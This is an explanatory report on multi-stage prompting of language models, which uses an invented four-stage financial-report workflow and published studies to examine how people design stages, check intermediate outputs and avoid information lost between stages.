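# Human work in multi-stage prompting: designing, checking and interpreting the stages of a language-model workflow

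## What multi-stage prompting leaves for people to do

Multi-stage prompting is the practice of splitting a task among several calls to a large language model (a program that answers written instructions with text) and feeding the output of one call into the next. For example, one call may summarize a long document and the next may translate the summary into French. The practice is also called prompt chaining or LLM chaining. It can be done by a person pasting text from one chat window into another, or by software that runs unattended. Either way, people still have to decide where to split the task, look at the intermediate outputs, and judge the result.

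In this report, a *prompt* is the text that a model receives in a call, made up of the instructions, any examples and the material to work on. A *stage* is one call with its own prompt, input and output. An *intermediate output* is what a stage produces for a later stage, and an *interface* is the point where that output becomes the later stage's input. A *workflow* is a task carried out by several stages in a fixed arrangement. A *step* is smaller than a stage and consists of one line of reasoning, or one action, within a run. Terms vary in the literature. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) uses "step" for a stage, while *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) uses "subtask".

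### One call, a workflow, an agent

Some outputs look like the product of several stages but come from one. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning as a series of steps before it answers. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes these steps as taking place "within the same prompt output". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues left chain of thought out of their survey of chaining for this reason. A person checking the work can read the reasoning afterwards and run the call again, but cannot correct a wrong number before the model builds on it.

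A workflow has such interfaces, and people usually know where they are before it runs. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers first published in December 2024, reserves the word "workflow" for systems in which models and tools follow predefined code paths. An *agent* is a model that chooses its own steps as it runs and uses tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. People can interrupt the run or read the *trace*, the record of its steps and intermediate outputs, but they cannot say beforehand what the steps will be.

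Real systems mix these arrangements. A stage in a fixed workflow may contain a long chain of thought. Anthropic also describes a pattern in which a central model splits the task during the run and assigns the parts to other models. It helps to ask who decided how to split the task, and when.

### A four-stage financial report

In an invented example, an analyst wants a one-page commentary on a company's 2025 results, and a developer builds a four-stage workflow to produce it. Amounts are in millions of euros.

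| Stage | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the figures | The text of the annual accounts and a list of figures to find | Revenue 418 (2025) and 380 (2024); operating profit 46 (2025) and 40 (2024) |
| Compute the changes | The four labelled figures | The same figures, with revenue up 10.0% and operating profit up 15.0% |
| Write the text | The figures and the changes | A draft page that begins with the rise in revenue |
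| Edit the text | The draft and a set of style rules | The finished commentary |

In this plain version, each stage receives only its own instructions and the previous stage's output. Only the extraction stage receives the accounts. The later stages work from the four numbers it extracts or from outputs derived from them.

### Design, checking and interpretation

People have three jobs in such a workflow. *Design* means dividing the task into stages, writing the prompts and deciding what each stage passes to the next. *Checking* means judging the intermediate outputs and stopping or correcting the wrong ones, for example by comparing the extracted figure of 380 with the accounts. *Interpretation* means deciding what the finished commentary implies about the company and what actions it justifies. A 10% rise in revenue might justify a larger loan, or it might only reflect higher prices, and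 nothing in the four stages would establish which.

One person can do all three jobs, but they are often split between people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues distinguish the "designer", who defines a workflow, from the "user", who receives its outputs. In Wu and colleagues' user study, the researchers built the default chains and the participants worked with them. The designer need not be a programmer. Platforms such as the open-source n8n let non-experts design workflows by connecting models to e-mail, databases and other services in a visual editor. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public n8n templates in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*. The models in these templates most often write text (31%) or extract information (18%), much as in the financial report.

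Subject experts can also work between stages, shaping the input to later ones instead of only approving the final result. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025), a framework for social scientists who use models to interpret texts, sets out a plan in which a model first proposes descriptive labels for short passages and may abstain when unsure. Researchers consolidate the labels into a codebook, which the model then applies. A further pass generates arguments for merging or splitting labels, and the researchers revise the codebook again before the model goes through the full collection.

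Checking is the job most likely to be assigned to no one. Tang and colleagues traced where model outputs go in the n8n templates. In 26.5% of them, an output can reach an outside service, such as an e-mail account or a database, with no detected check, and in another 41.8% it passes only through automatic logic first. They found an explicit human approval before such an action in 167 templates, or 2.8%. That figure probably understates how much people control. They searched for approval components and phrases such as "wait for approval", so a workflow that saves a reply as a draft for a person to send could be missed. Public templates are also partly demonstrations, and a company may add approvals to its private copy. Even so, a designer who starts from one of these templates will usually have to add a human check.

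Another model can stand in for a person in some of this. *MoFlow* (2026) includes a prompt that puts a model in the designer's seat: it supplies the task, the operations chosen so far and a catalogue of permitted ones, and asks for the next additions with a one-line reason for each. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) goes further with an algorithm called OneFlow, in which one model proposes workflows, another revises them to cut cost, and a search over 20 rounds keeps the candidate with the highest value of

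α × performance − β × cost.

People still set the weights α and β and supply the test questions with known answers on which the algorithm measures performance. Benchmarks come with an answer key, but for the financial commentary, someone who knows what a correct commentary looks like would have to write one.

Models also take over checking, as when one call produces a draft and another criticises it. Interpretation is harder to hand over. A model can write a paragraph on what the results mean, but someone still has to interpret that paragraph and decide what to do, such as whether to make a loan.

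### Why the designer often cannot judge the output

Suppose the company in the example sold a division during 2025, so its accounts now contain two revenue figures for 2024. The income statement shows 380, restated to exclude the division. A five-year summary still shows 440, the figure the company first reported. Revenue for 2025 covers only the remaining businesses, so 380 is the right comparison.

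If the extraction stage returns 440, the commentary will be wrong even if every later stage works properly. The computing stage calculates that sales fell by 5.0%, when they actually rose by 10.0%. The writing stage turns this into a fluent account of a company whose profits grew despite falling sales, and the editing stage tidies the prose.

The developer who wrote the extraction prompt can confirm that the output has the right format and that the number 440 does appear in the accounts. Both tests pass. To see the error one has to know what a restatement is, which the analyst does and the developer may well not. But the analyst may never see the extracted figures, because the developer had no reason to display them. And the bank manager who reads the finished page has neither the figures nor the accounts, only a plausible story. (Even an analyst who is shown the figures may accept a wrong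 one, a failure known as overreliance.)

One of the templates that Tang and colleagues examined closely, which reads invoices that users upload, has the same gap. Software converts the image to text, a model extracts fields such as the amount due, and code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who can approve the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. Tang and colleagues point out that the automatic checks deal with malformed, inconsistent or duplicate output and do not fully validate the fields against the original invoice. A wrong amount could therefore pass through if the record is well formed and nothing about it looks odd. The template's designer evidently knew a lot about how records go wrong, but catching this error would require knowing what the particular invoice should say.

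### From crowd work to prompt chains

Workflows divided tasks in this way before language models, with people doing each stage. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a word processor that paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to shorten and proofread a writer's paragraphs. Roughly 30% of the results on open-ended tasks were poor. One worker fixed a single letter in an error-filled paragraph and stopped, and another, asked to reword a phrase, inserted a string of synonyms that ruined the sentence. Workers also introduced new errors, which compounded when one person's output became another's input. To address these problems, Soylent used a workflow called Find-Fix-Verify, in which workers mark the passages that need attention in one round, rewrite them in the next, and filter out the bad rewrites in the last.

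Wu and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2021 and 2022, crediting crowdsourcing for it. They used it to work around models' poor multi-step reasoning rather than crowd workers' limited attention and effort. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model break a problem into easier subproblems and solve them in order, adding the earlier answers to each new prompt. Asked to join the last letters of twelve words, a version of GPT-3 succeeded 74.0% of the time with this method and 31.8% with chain of thought. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, arranged the stages like a computer program, in which a top-level prompt calls specialised handlers. A developer can debug each handler alone or replace it with ordinary software such as a calculator. By August 2023 Grunde-McLaughlin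 and colleagues had gathered 39 papers on chaining to compare with 68 on crowdsourcing workflows, and they observed that such workflows can take a lot of effort to create and oversee.

### What stronger models and agents have changed

Much of that early splitting compensated for weak models. Khot and colleagues used a separate chain of stages to pick out one letter of a word because their version of GPT-3 could not do it reliably, even with many examples. Anthropic now tells developers to look for the simplest arrangement and says that a single well-prepared call is usually enough for many applications. According to *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026), a strong model can often recover from a vague request, and careful prompting is worth the effort when a task is ambiguous, repeated, high-stakes or spread over several steps. This advice is practitioners' judgement, which is consistent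 with the general improvement in models but does not show how many old workflows would now fit into one call.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* comes closer to a measurement. Across seven benchmarks, one agent matched workflows built from several agents running on the same model, and did so at lower cost because it did not have to process the shared text again for each role. But the single agent still took on the roles one after another, over several turns of one conversation. The result is therefore evidence against the need for separate agents, but it does not settle whether separate stages are needed. In the financial report, a single conversation would also keep the accounts in the model's context while it writes the text, which the plain four-stage version does not do.

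Design work has shifted too. Early workflows relied on labour-intensive manual design, according to *Chat2Workflow* (2026), and research has since turned towards having models generate them. With an agent, there may be no workflow to design. In the usual pattern Anthropic describes, a person gives a command or talks the task through, then the agent plans and works independently, and it may pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when it meets an obstacle. People set the goal, the tools, the stopping conditions and when the agent must ask for input. The way these systems operate suggests that people's effort moves from writing stages towards supervising them, but none of these sources measured the hours spent.

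The move is also far from complete, and many people still write stages. Planning and agentic execution was the main task in only 17% of the n8n templates that Tang and colleagues wrote about in a June 2026 paper, and models were most often placed between two pieces of ordinary program logic.

An agent that takes over the financial report might read the five-year summary first, compute the changes twice, or fetch last year's accounts. Because nobody wrote an extraction stage, nothing ensures that four labelled figures appear in one place where an analyst can check them. The 440 is somewhere in the trace, and its location may change from run to run.

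## Splitting the task and writing the stage prompts

Designing a workflow is much like designing software, except that most of the parts are written instructions whose effects are hard to predict. *Prompt Sapper* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out an order for the work: clarify what the task requires, divide it, write a prompt for each stage, test each stage on its own, then test them together. Designers repeat these steps many times, but the order still matters, because rewording a prompt takes minutes, while dividing the task differently changes what every later stage receives.

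Clarifying the task takes more work than it seems to. "A one-page commentary on the 2025 results" doesn't specify who will read it, or which figure to use for last year's revenue when the accounts contain two. Prompt Sapper, a tool for building workflows without code, includes a chatbot that asks the designer clarifying questions. In a trial with 12 students, participants spent about ten minutes answering four to seven rounds of questions about a vague idea, such as a service to help people prepare for interviews.

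### Whether to split at all

Much of the early evidence for splitting comes from the 20-person study in *AI Chains*. Wu and colleagues ran it on LaMDA, a Google model about as capable as GPT-3. Each participant did one task twice, once in a plain text box and once with a three-stage workflow. Ten turned blunt feedback on someone's presentation into a friendly review with suggestions for each of three problems. The other ten made English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris.

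Two raters, who did not know which method had produced which result, preferred the workflow's result 85% and 80% of the time. Participants felt more in control with the workflow (6.2 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), and the difference in time was not significant. With the text box, they often reran the same prompt, hoping for a better result. They did this less with the workflow, and their edits mostly refined the model's output.

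The split produced good results, but the researchers designed it, so the study cannot show that a designer working alone would find one as good. Still, 11 of the 20 participants managed to change the supplied workflow and run their own version. The results also depend on the model used. It failed to follow a single prompt in which one participant asked it to translate a sentence and then write more sentences about travel in Paris, which a current model should be able to do easily.

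Splitting can also be expensive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt three crowdsourcing workflows on GPT-3.5 and compared each with one call to the same model.

| Task | Calls per workflow run | Workflow time | One-call time | What the workflow gained | Where it did no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of nouns into a taxonomy | 18,898 | 44 minutes | 24 seconds | It lost no items and invented none | Accuracy of the categories |
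| Shorten a text | 127 | 105 seconds | 9 seconds | It came closer to long target lengths | Transitions between sentences |
| Write a short story | 2,398 | 24 minutes | 22 seconds | Readers found the stories more original | Plot and coherence |

The workflow's advantage is clearest for the taxonomy task, where about 84% of the one-call taxonomies left out at least one item. The story result is weaker than it looks because, although readers preferred the workflow's stories overall by 112 votes to 88, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if readers had no preference. For the shortening task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tried a single prompt that told the model to go through the workflow's steps itself. It took 44 seconds and behaved much like the full workflow, though it hit the target lengths less accurately. Some of the benefit of splitting a task may therefore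 come from spelling out the procedure, which a single prompt can also do.

All of this work is old for the field, and some of these splits existed only because GPT-3.5 could not take in enough text at once. The more recent *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* does not settle whether to use one call or several.

The safest course is to compare the approaches on the task at hand. For the financial report, an analyst could prepare ten sets of accounts with known answers, and the developer could run them through a single call with a carefully written prompt and then through the four stages. If the single call gets all ten right, the four stages cannot do better on those ten. This is limited evidence, because a call that fails on one set in four would still get all ten right about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). An agent is worth including in the comparison when the steps vary from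 case to case, for instance if some accounts lack last year's figures and the system has to look for them elsewhere. When the accounts always arrive in the same form, letting an agent choose its own steps mostly makes the run harder to check.

Some reasons for splitting a task have little to do with how capable the model is, so a stronger model does not remove them. In *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) watched three designers and a developer build workflows in a visual editor. One participant wanted ideas for summer holiday activities and knew that a single prompt would do, but built a general stage for ideas and a second stage to pick out the summer ones, so that the season could be changed later. Another had the model propose three story outlines and chose one before the model wrote any paragraphs. In the financial report, too, the analyst may want the four figures on display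 even if one call could write the whole page correctly.

### Choosing the stages

In *AI Chains*, Wu and colleagues reviewed 73 published demonstrations of language models to find jobs that one call could do well. They identified eight basic operations. One sorts an input into categories. Three draw new material from the model (a fact, a piece of writing or a list of ideas). The other four extract information from existing material, rewrite it, split it into points, or combine several points into one text.

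The workflow for the presentation feedback used three of these operations. It split the feedback into separate problems, asked for ideas on each problem in its own call, and combined everything into one paragraph. The separate calls kept the suggestions for one problem from influencing those for the next, but Wu and colleagues also saw a drawback. A speaker may fail to engage the audience because they talk too quietly, and a call given only one of these problems cannot connect the two.

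The same thing can happen in the financial report if a developer extracts revenue in one stage and operating profit in another. When the company sells a division, the restatement is likely to affect both lines, and a model that sees them together has a better chance of detecting it. It makes sense to split the task where the parts depend on each other least, and those places are easier to find for someone who knows the subject.

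The right size for a stage depends on the model. In their GPT-3.5 case studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that tasks sized for crowd workers were often too big for the model. The original taxonomy workflow gave each worker eight items to categorise, but the model tended to lump them together, so the researchers gave it one at a time. They also split the rewriting stage of the shortening workflow into separate prompts for editing, merging and deleting. They concluded that model workflows need more support than crowd workflows in designing subtasks and validating results.

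This is partly because several crowd workers bring different views without being told to, while repeated calls to one model tend to return similar answers. The story workflow kept producing suggestions such as "Add more detail to the story". Validation was also harder because asking the model to judge "quality" was too vague, so the researchers had to name each fault it should look for. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expected newer models to need less of this splitting. A designer who inherits an old workflow could start by merging two neighbouring stages to see whether anything gets worse.

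Some stages do not need a model. Across eight workflows from the PromptChainer study and its pilots, Wu and colleagues counted 27 model calls and 17 pieces of ordinary code, most of them ready-made helpers for jobs like splitting a numbered list into items. The second stage of the financial report is a good candidate for replacement because one line of code can divide 418 by 380 and give the same answer every time.

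### Writing the prompts and fixing the output

In *AI Chains*, Wu and colleagues built each stage prompt from a template containing a description of the job, labels for the input and expected output and, where available, a few worked examples. Each stage also had its own temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. They used 0.7 for listing ideas and 0 for sorting into categories. Four of the flashcard makers raised the temperature for ideas and lowered it for translation, which a single prompt would not allow because it has to use one temperature for everything.

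A prompt for the extraction stage of the financial report might read:

> Find revenue and operating profit for 2025 and 2024 in the annual accounts below. Take them from the income statement, in millions of euros. If another part of the accounts gives a different figure for the same year, include that figure too, with its page number. If a figure is missing, write "not found". Put each figure on its own line, after its label and year.

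The second and third sentences depend on knowing how accounts work, and the developer would probably have to get them from the analyst. The third also creates a problem, because the next stage is designed for four figures and may now receive five for a company that has sold a division. If code does the arithmetic, it might stop with an error or, worse, compare 2025 with whichever 2024 figure comes last.

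The PromptChainer study describes this kind of accident. Wu and colleagues give the example of a designer who edits one prompt and unintentionally makes the model return a numbered list where it used to return short phrases. The edited stage may look better than before, yet the later stages can no longer read its output and the whole workflow breaks. So the designer has to treat the output format as an agreement between two stages and change both sides together. For the financial report, the conflicting figure could go in a separate field that the arithmetic ignores and the analyst sees. (What else should cross an interface, and how much accuracy a workflow loses when something is left out, is a larger question.)

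More instructions do not always help. When the story workflow kept repeating suggestions, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the earlier ones to the prompt as a list of banned ideas. The new suggestions then seemed to follow the banned ones more closely. The researchers had not tested this systematically, but they removed the list and had a separate stage compare new suggestions with earlier ones, which worked better.

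Code can sometimes fix a problem that better prompts cannot. The taxonomy workflow produced categories that were too broad, even with prompts written to prevent this. A rule that deleted any category name containing "and", "or", a comma or a slash solved the problem without another model call. Such rules need carefully chosen criteria, because they can also reject good output. In the story workflow, a rule that rejected any rewrite more than one and a half times the length of the original removed many of the most descriptive passages, and in some rounds it left no edits at all.

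### Testing one stage and testing the whole

PromptChainer let users test a workflow in three ways. They could run a single stage on an input they made up, run the whole workflow with a log of each stage's output, or pause between two stages and edit the intermediate output before the next stage used it.

- To test the extraction stage alone, the developer gives it accounts with a restatement and checks that it returns 380 as the 2024 revenue.
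- An end-to-end run on the same accounts shows whether the finished commentary reports a 10% rise.
- If the commentary is wrong, the developer can pause after extraction, type in the correct figures and run the rest. A correct commentary at that point suggests that the later stages can do their job when they receive the right numbers.

Designers need to both test each stage alone and run the full workflow, because prompts that work separately can still fail together. A writing stage might handle "revenue up 10.0%" correctly but mishandle "not found", an input that nobody included when testing the stage alone.

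Of the four people in the PromptChainer study, one laid out blank stages for the whole task before writing any prompts. The other three worked on one stage at a time. One of them tested each stage carefully before moving on, while the other two wrote rough prompts and left refinement for later. Four people are too few to show which approach works better, but leaving refinement for later has a risk: improving an early prompt can change its output after the designer has fitted later prompts to the old output.

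Even people who can see every stage may lose track of how the stages fit together. In the *AI Chains* study, four of the 20 participants could not tell how changing one piece of data would affect the final result. They were working with three stages, whereas the workflows in the PromptChainer study averaged five or six parts.

### When the model or the data change

A workflow that passed its tests can fail months later, even if nobody has edited it, because the supplier has replaced the model or the accounts have begun to arrive in a new layout. Some changes are easy to notice because the program stops with an error, as it does when an input field has the wrong name. Cheng and colleagues had students write small programs that used both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the students lost time because the input field was called "prompt" for one model and "messages" for the other.

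Changes in how a model follows a prompt are harder to catch. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note in their survey that different models can respond differently to the same wording. The output may still look fine. Designers can guard against this by keeping the test inputs and their correct answers and rerunning the tests after every change, first on each stage and then on the whole workflow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues proposed a shared library of stages that would come with such tests, so that designers could see how each stage performed on a newly released model.

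They also warned that designers tend to get stuck making small wording changes when the problem may be how the task was split. This is more likely after a switch to a new model, because the old prompts almost work and adding a few words seems to fix each failure. After many such fixes, it may be quicker to ask whether the stage is needed.

The user studies of workflow building give little indication of how many hours this upkeep takes. Participants in the *AI Chains* and PromptChainer studies each spent about 90 minutes, including preparation, so the researchers saw only first attempts and early repairs. Measuring upkeep would require following a team through several changes of model.

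### How automatic prompt optimisation works

Software can take over part of the rewording. A prompt optimiser runs a workflow on examples, scores the results and looks for prompts that score higher. *GEPA* (2025) describes one that works on any system containing one or more prompts. Its name is short for Genetic-Pareto. Applied to the financial report, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The designer supplies the workflow with its first prompts, a collection of example accounts, and a way to score the output, such as the number of extracted figures that match the correct ones.
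2. The optimiser runs the workflow on some of the examples and keeps the traces.
3. A language model reads the traces and writes down in plain words what went wrong, for instance that the extraction stage took 2024 revenue from the five-year summary.
4. The optimiser proposes a new prompt that addresses the diagnosis, then tests it.
5. It keeps the prompts on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other prompt beats across the board. One version may do best on restated accounts and another on accounts with missing figures, and the optimiser can combine the lessons of both in the next attempt.

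This method uses a written diagnosis, whereas reinforcement learning gradually adjusts the model itself using only a score. When a score of three out of four shows that a figure is wrong, a trace can show where that figure came from. This helps to explain why *GEPA* reports large gains, often from only a few trial runs, while the reinforcement learning it was compared with used 24,000. It also reports beating MIPROv2, which it calls the leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Those problems have definite answers, so they are close to ideal for a method that depends on scoring.

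### How much of the design work is left

An optimiser still needs the things in the first item of that list, and preparing them involves most of the difficult decisions. If none of the example accounts includes a restatement, no trace will show the problem and the optimiser will have no basis for a rule about it. If whoever prepared the correct answers took 440 from the five-year summary, the optimiser will reward prompts that make the same mistake. A score that counts matching figures doesn't measure whether the commentary misleads its reader.

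People usually decide how to divide the task into stages as well. GEPA improves the prompts in a system that someone has already laid out, so it could improve all four prompts in the financial report without checking whether the task needs four. Some methods, such as OneFlow, search for the layout, but they too depend on people for the examples and the scoring. Optimisation should help most with upkeep. When a new model arrives, the designer can keep the examples and the scoring rule and let the software look for new wording.

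*Prompt Sapper* comes closest to testing whether automation removes the design work, because the tool can generate a first workflow from a written description. Cheng and colleagues had 12 students produce 24 workflows this way. Eighteen ran as generated, and the other six needed only small changes to their prompts. Most of the students, however, said they still had to add stages or adjust prompts to get what they wanted. A workflow can also run and still give a wrong result, as a financial workflow that extracts 440 does.

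In a separate study, 18 students each built three sets of four small programs, one set in Python, one in Prompt Sapper without the generator, and one in Prompt Sapper with it. The sets took an average of 39, 29 and 28 minutes respectively. Nearly all of the time saved came from the visual editor, which helped students avoid syntax errors and searches through documentation. The generator saved only one more minute, which was not statistically significant. One task needed a branch, with one prompt for questions about code and another for everything else. Students took slightly longer on this task with the generator than without it (an average of 530 seconds against 486). The generator could not produce branches, so they had to add them by hand.

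Even these times leave out much of the design work, because the researchers gave the students a document with the goal of each task, the general approach, the models to use and test cases for checking the result. The study mainly timed the students assembling the workflows.

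## Deciding what each stage passes to the next

A workflow can mislead its reader even when every stage follows its prompt exactly. Suppose the operating profit of 46 in the financial report includes a one-off gain of 8 from the sale of a warehouse, and the accounts mention this gain only in a note. Without it, profit fell from 40 to 38. The extraction stage correctly returns the four figures requested, and the computing stage correctly reports that operating profit rose by 15.0%. The writing stage then describes a company whose profit is growing faster than its sales.

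The extraction stage's input included information about the warehouse, but nothing in its prompt instructed the model to pass that on. This interface is *lossy*, meaning that it leaves out information a later stage needs. Passing on false information is a different problem. Testing the extraction stage alone won't reveal the loss, because the test only checks whether the four figures are correct, and they are.

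### Three ways to pass information on

A designer has three basic options for the input to the writing stage.

| The writing stage receives | Does the warehouse sale reach it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last output | Only if both earlier stages wrote it down | Anything left out once is gone |
| All earlier outputs | Only if an earlier stage wrote it down | The input grows with every stage |
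| The last output and the accounts | Yes, but the model still has to notice it | The accounts may be very long |

The last option is *re-grounding*, which means giving a later stage the original problem or source again. Passing all earlier outputs instead would not help in this example, because the sale does not appear in any of them.

Published methods differ in what they pass from one stage to the next. Least-to-most prompting passes on all earlier answers, while Decomposed Prompting gives each handler only its own part of the question. The same choice arises when an agent's history grows too long and software has to shorten it. *RECAP* (2026) describes a method that keeps the original task prompt, a summary of the work so far and the latest action with its result. *ACE* (2026) puts the full task description at the start of the context at every step.

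Keeping the task description preserves the instructions but not the facts an agent has found. *ContextRender* (2026) gives the example of an agent splitting a dinner bill among roommates. At turn 18, the agent needed an email address it had looked up at turn 8. Software that kept the most recent results dropped the address, and so did software that kept the results most relevant to payments.

### How much accuracy an interface can cost

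Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this loss by running the same workflow in two versions. In the plain version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the re-grounded version, it also received the original problem. The model, stages, prompts and limit on output length stayed the same, so that

tax = accuracy with the original problem visible − accuracy without it.

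The tests covered 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from nine organisations. Each test used 200 problems from either GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems, or MATH-500, a set of more advanced mathematics problems. The main workflow had four stages: list the quantities and the question, write the expressions to compute, solve them, and format the answer.

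The largest tax was for Google's gemma-3-12B on MATH-500.

| Arrangement | Problems solved, out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, original problem hidden after the first | 30 | 15.0% |
| Four stages, original problem always visible | 111 | 55.5% |
| One call | 159 | 79.5% |

The tax is 55.5 − 15.0 = 40.5 points. The plain workflow trailed the single call by 64.5 points, so re-grounding recovered about 63% of the gap, which is also the median across all 322 comparisons in which the single call led by more than five points. Even with re-grounding, gemma-3-12B lost the other 24 points by working in these four stages. The re-grounded four-stage workflow beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so anyone who finds a large tax should first ask whether the task needs splitting.

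The 40.5-point tax is an extreme case, but of the twenty models that ran the four-stage workflow under the same conditions, 17 had a tax statistically distinguishable from zero on MATH-500 and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Newer models were also affected. For example, gemma-4-12B, which solves 86.5% of the MATH-500 problems in one call, lost 37.0 points.

Re-grounding also makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might improve accuracy. To test this, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo on GSM-Hard that replaced all but at most one word of the problem with blanks, keeping its layout and word count. Accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models tested, so the benefit came from the content of the problem. But they ran no placebo on MATH-500, and they never tested the plain workflow with the extra tokens used for something else, such as a second attempt.

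### What one stage writes and what the next may do

Part of the tax depends on how the designer words a single prompt. Bu and colleagues took a three-stage workflow and changed two things about the output of one stage. The first was its *content*: the stage either condensed the problem to its numerical quantities and the question, or also kept "every relationship stated between them". The second was its *form*, a list or plain prose. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in points was:

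| | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships kept | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A condensed list can leave out how the numbers in a problem are related. In an invented example, Anna has 12 more stamps than Ben, they have 50 together, and the question is how many Ben has. The list "12; 50; Ben's stamps" contains both numbers and the question, but nobody could work out from it that the answer is 19. A prose version has to connect the numbers somehow, which may be why prose usually hurt results less.

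When the output was a list, the clause about relationships lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. In the financial report, a similar clause might ask the extraction stage for "anything the accounts say about what these figures include or whether they can be compared". The extraction would then include the warehouse and the restated revenue.

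Some of the effect came from the phrase "numerical quantities" itself, since a model asked for numbers may well return only numbers. When Bu and colleagues reworded the three-stage workflow without mathematical vocabulary, the drop in MATH-500 score from using a condensed list shrank by 11.5 to 35.0 points on each of the seven models that had shown a drop. The same rewording did not remove the drop in a four-stage workflow.

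They also varied the *receiver*, the stage that reads the output. It either had to write down only the expressions to compute, or could reason step by step first. Making it answer immediately raised the tax for 10 of 11 models on each benchmark. A stage that can reason has some chance of reconstructing what is missing, but it cannot work out from 46 and 40 alone that the numbers refer to a warehouse.

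### Where to show the source again

Bu and colleagues tested whether the earliest stage, on which all the others build, is the best one to re-ground when there is room to re-ground only one. In their workflow, the first stage restated the whole problem, the second condensed it into a list and the third solved it, so the loss lay between the second and third stages.

On MATH-500, re-grounding only the third stage raised gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as re-grounding every stage (25.0 points). Re-grounding only the second stage lowered it by 2.5 points. Re-grounding the third stage worked better than re-grounding the second for all seven models tested, on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, every model did worse with the second stage re-grounded than with no re-grounding, by 0.5 to 7.0 points.

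The earlier repair fails to help, probably because the second stage already has a full restatement and is still prompted to pass on a condensed list, so the missing information never reaches the stage that solves the problem. It is less clear why the repair does harm.

In the financial report, the extraction stage has the accounts but leaves information out of its output, so the computing and writing stages don't receive it. The writing stage should get the accounts, because it has to explain the rise in profit. Giving them to the computing stage would achieve little while its prompt asks only for figures and percentages.

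### The predictions that failed

Bu and colleagues wrote down predictions in dated files before scoring them, and many turned out wrong.

- They expected that showing half of the problem would recover at least 30% of the tax. On all three models it recovered almost nothing, and even three quarters of the problem recovered only 15% to 40%.
- They expected content to matter at least twice as much as form on GSM-Hard. This held on at most one of four models.
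- When the loss came at the first interface, they expected re-grounding the second stage to help more than re-grounding the third. The two helped about equally.
- They expected the causes of the tax to be the same in newer models. On MATH-500, most older models lost more through what the sender wrote, but gemma-4-12B lost mainly when the receiver could not reason first.

The most informative failure was of a rule predicting that a stage loses accuracy after a lossy interface if it must answer straight away, but not if it can reason. Bu and colleagues sealed their predictions and then ran a workflow with one stage of each kind, both reading condensed lists. The result was the reverse on all four models. With gemma-3-12B, re-grounding the stage that answered straight away gained 9.0 points, while re-grounding the stage that could reason gained 46.0. The stage that could reason also did the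 solving, so the loss may fall on whichever stage does the hardest work, but the test could not separate the two explanations.

The registration had been written for another project, a classifier that would use a workflow's prompts to choose which stages to re-ground. Bu and colleagues never scored its seven main predictions and withdrew them after the experiments ended; their data contradict five of them. They also decided how to group the statistical tests after results had started to come in. Their openness about these problems makes the measured tax easier to trust, but they have no theory that would let a designer find the interface where the tax occurs by reading the prompts.

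### Larger models and other tasks

The paper is a preprint under review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its models have at most 24 billion parameters, both main benchmarks are mathematical, and Bu and colleagues wrote the stages themselves. By the third stage, the plain version has dropped the first stage's output as well as the original problem, so the tax combines both losses. The paper's only clean comparison outside mathematics used LastLetter, a task with checkable answers, and covered two models. The tax was smaller in all four comparisons, for instance 7.5 points instead of 27.0.

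Much larger models can also lose information between calls. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's gpt-6-astra and gpt-6.1-sol, on 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In a second, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models scored lower with the notes, even though 300 characters were enough to state every rule.

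The loss came mostly from writing summaries of summaries. On the ten games where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, the chain of notes averaged 1.65 points out of 5, and the single agent averaged 4.24. When each note-writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, the chain's average rose to 3.47 with notes of the same length. Across all 56 games, the gain was smaller. The chain's average rose from 3.77 to 4.16, compared with 4.41 for the single agent.

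Liu also tried asking for a revision of the old note, or for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Neither helped much. The relationships clause succeeded because the first stage in a mathematics workflow receives the whole problem and can copy the relationships if instructed to. An agent that has played one round may not have worked out the rule yet, so no instruction can make it write the rule down. It needs the earlier evidence, which for a later note-writer means re-grounding after the loss.

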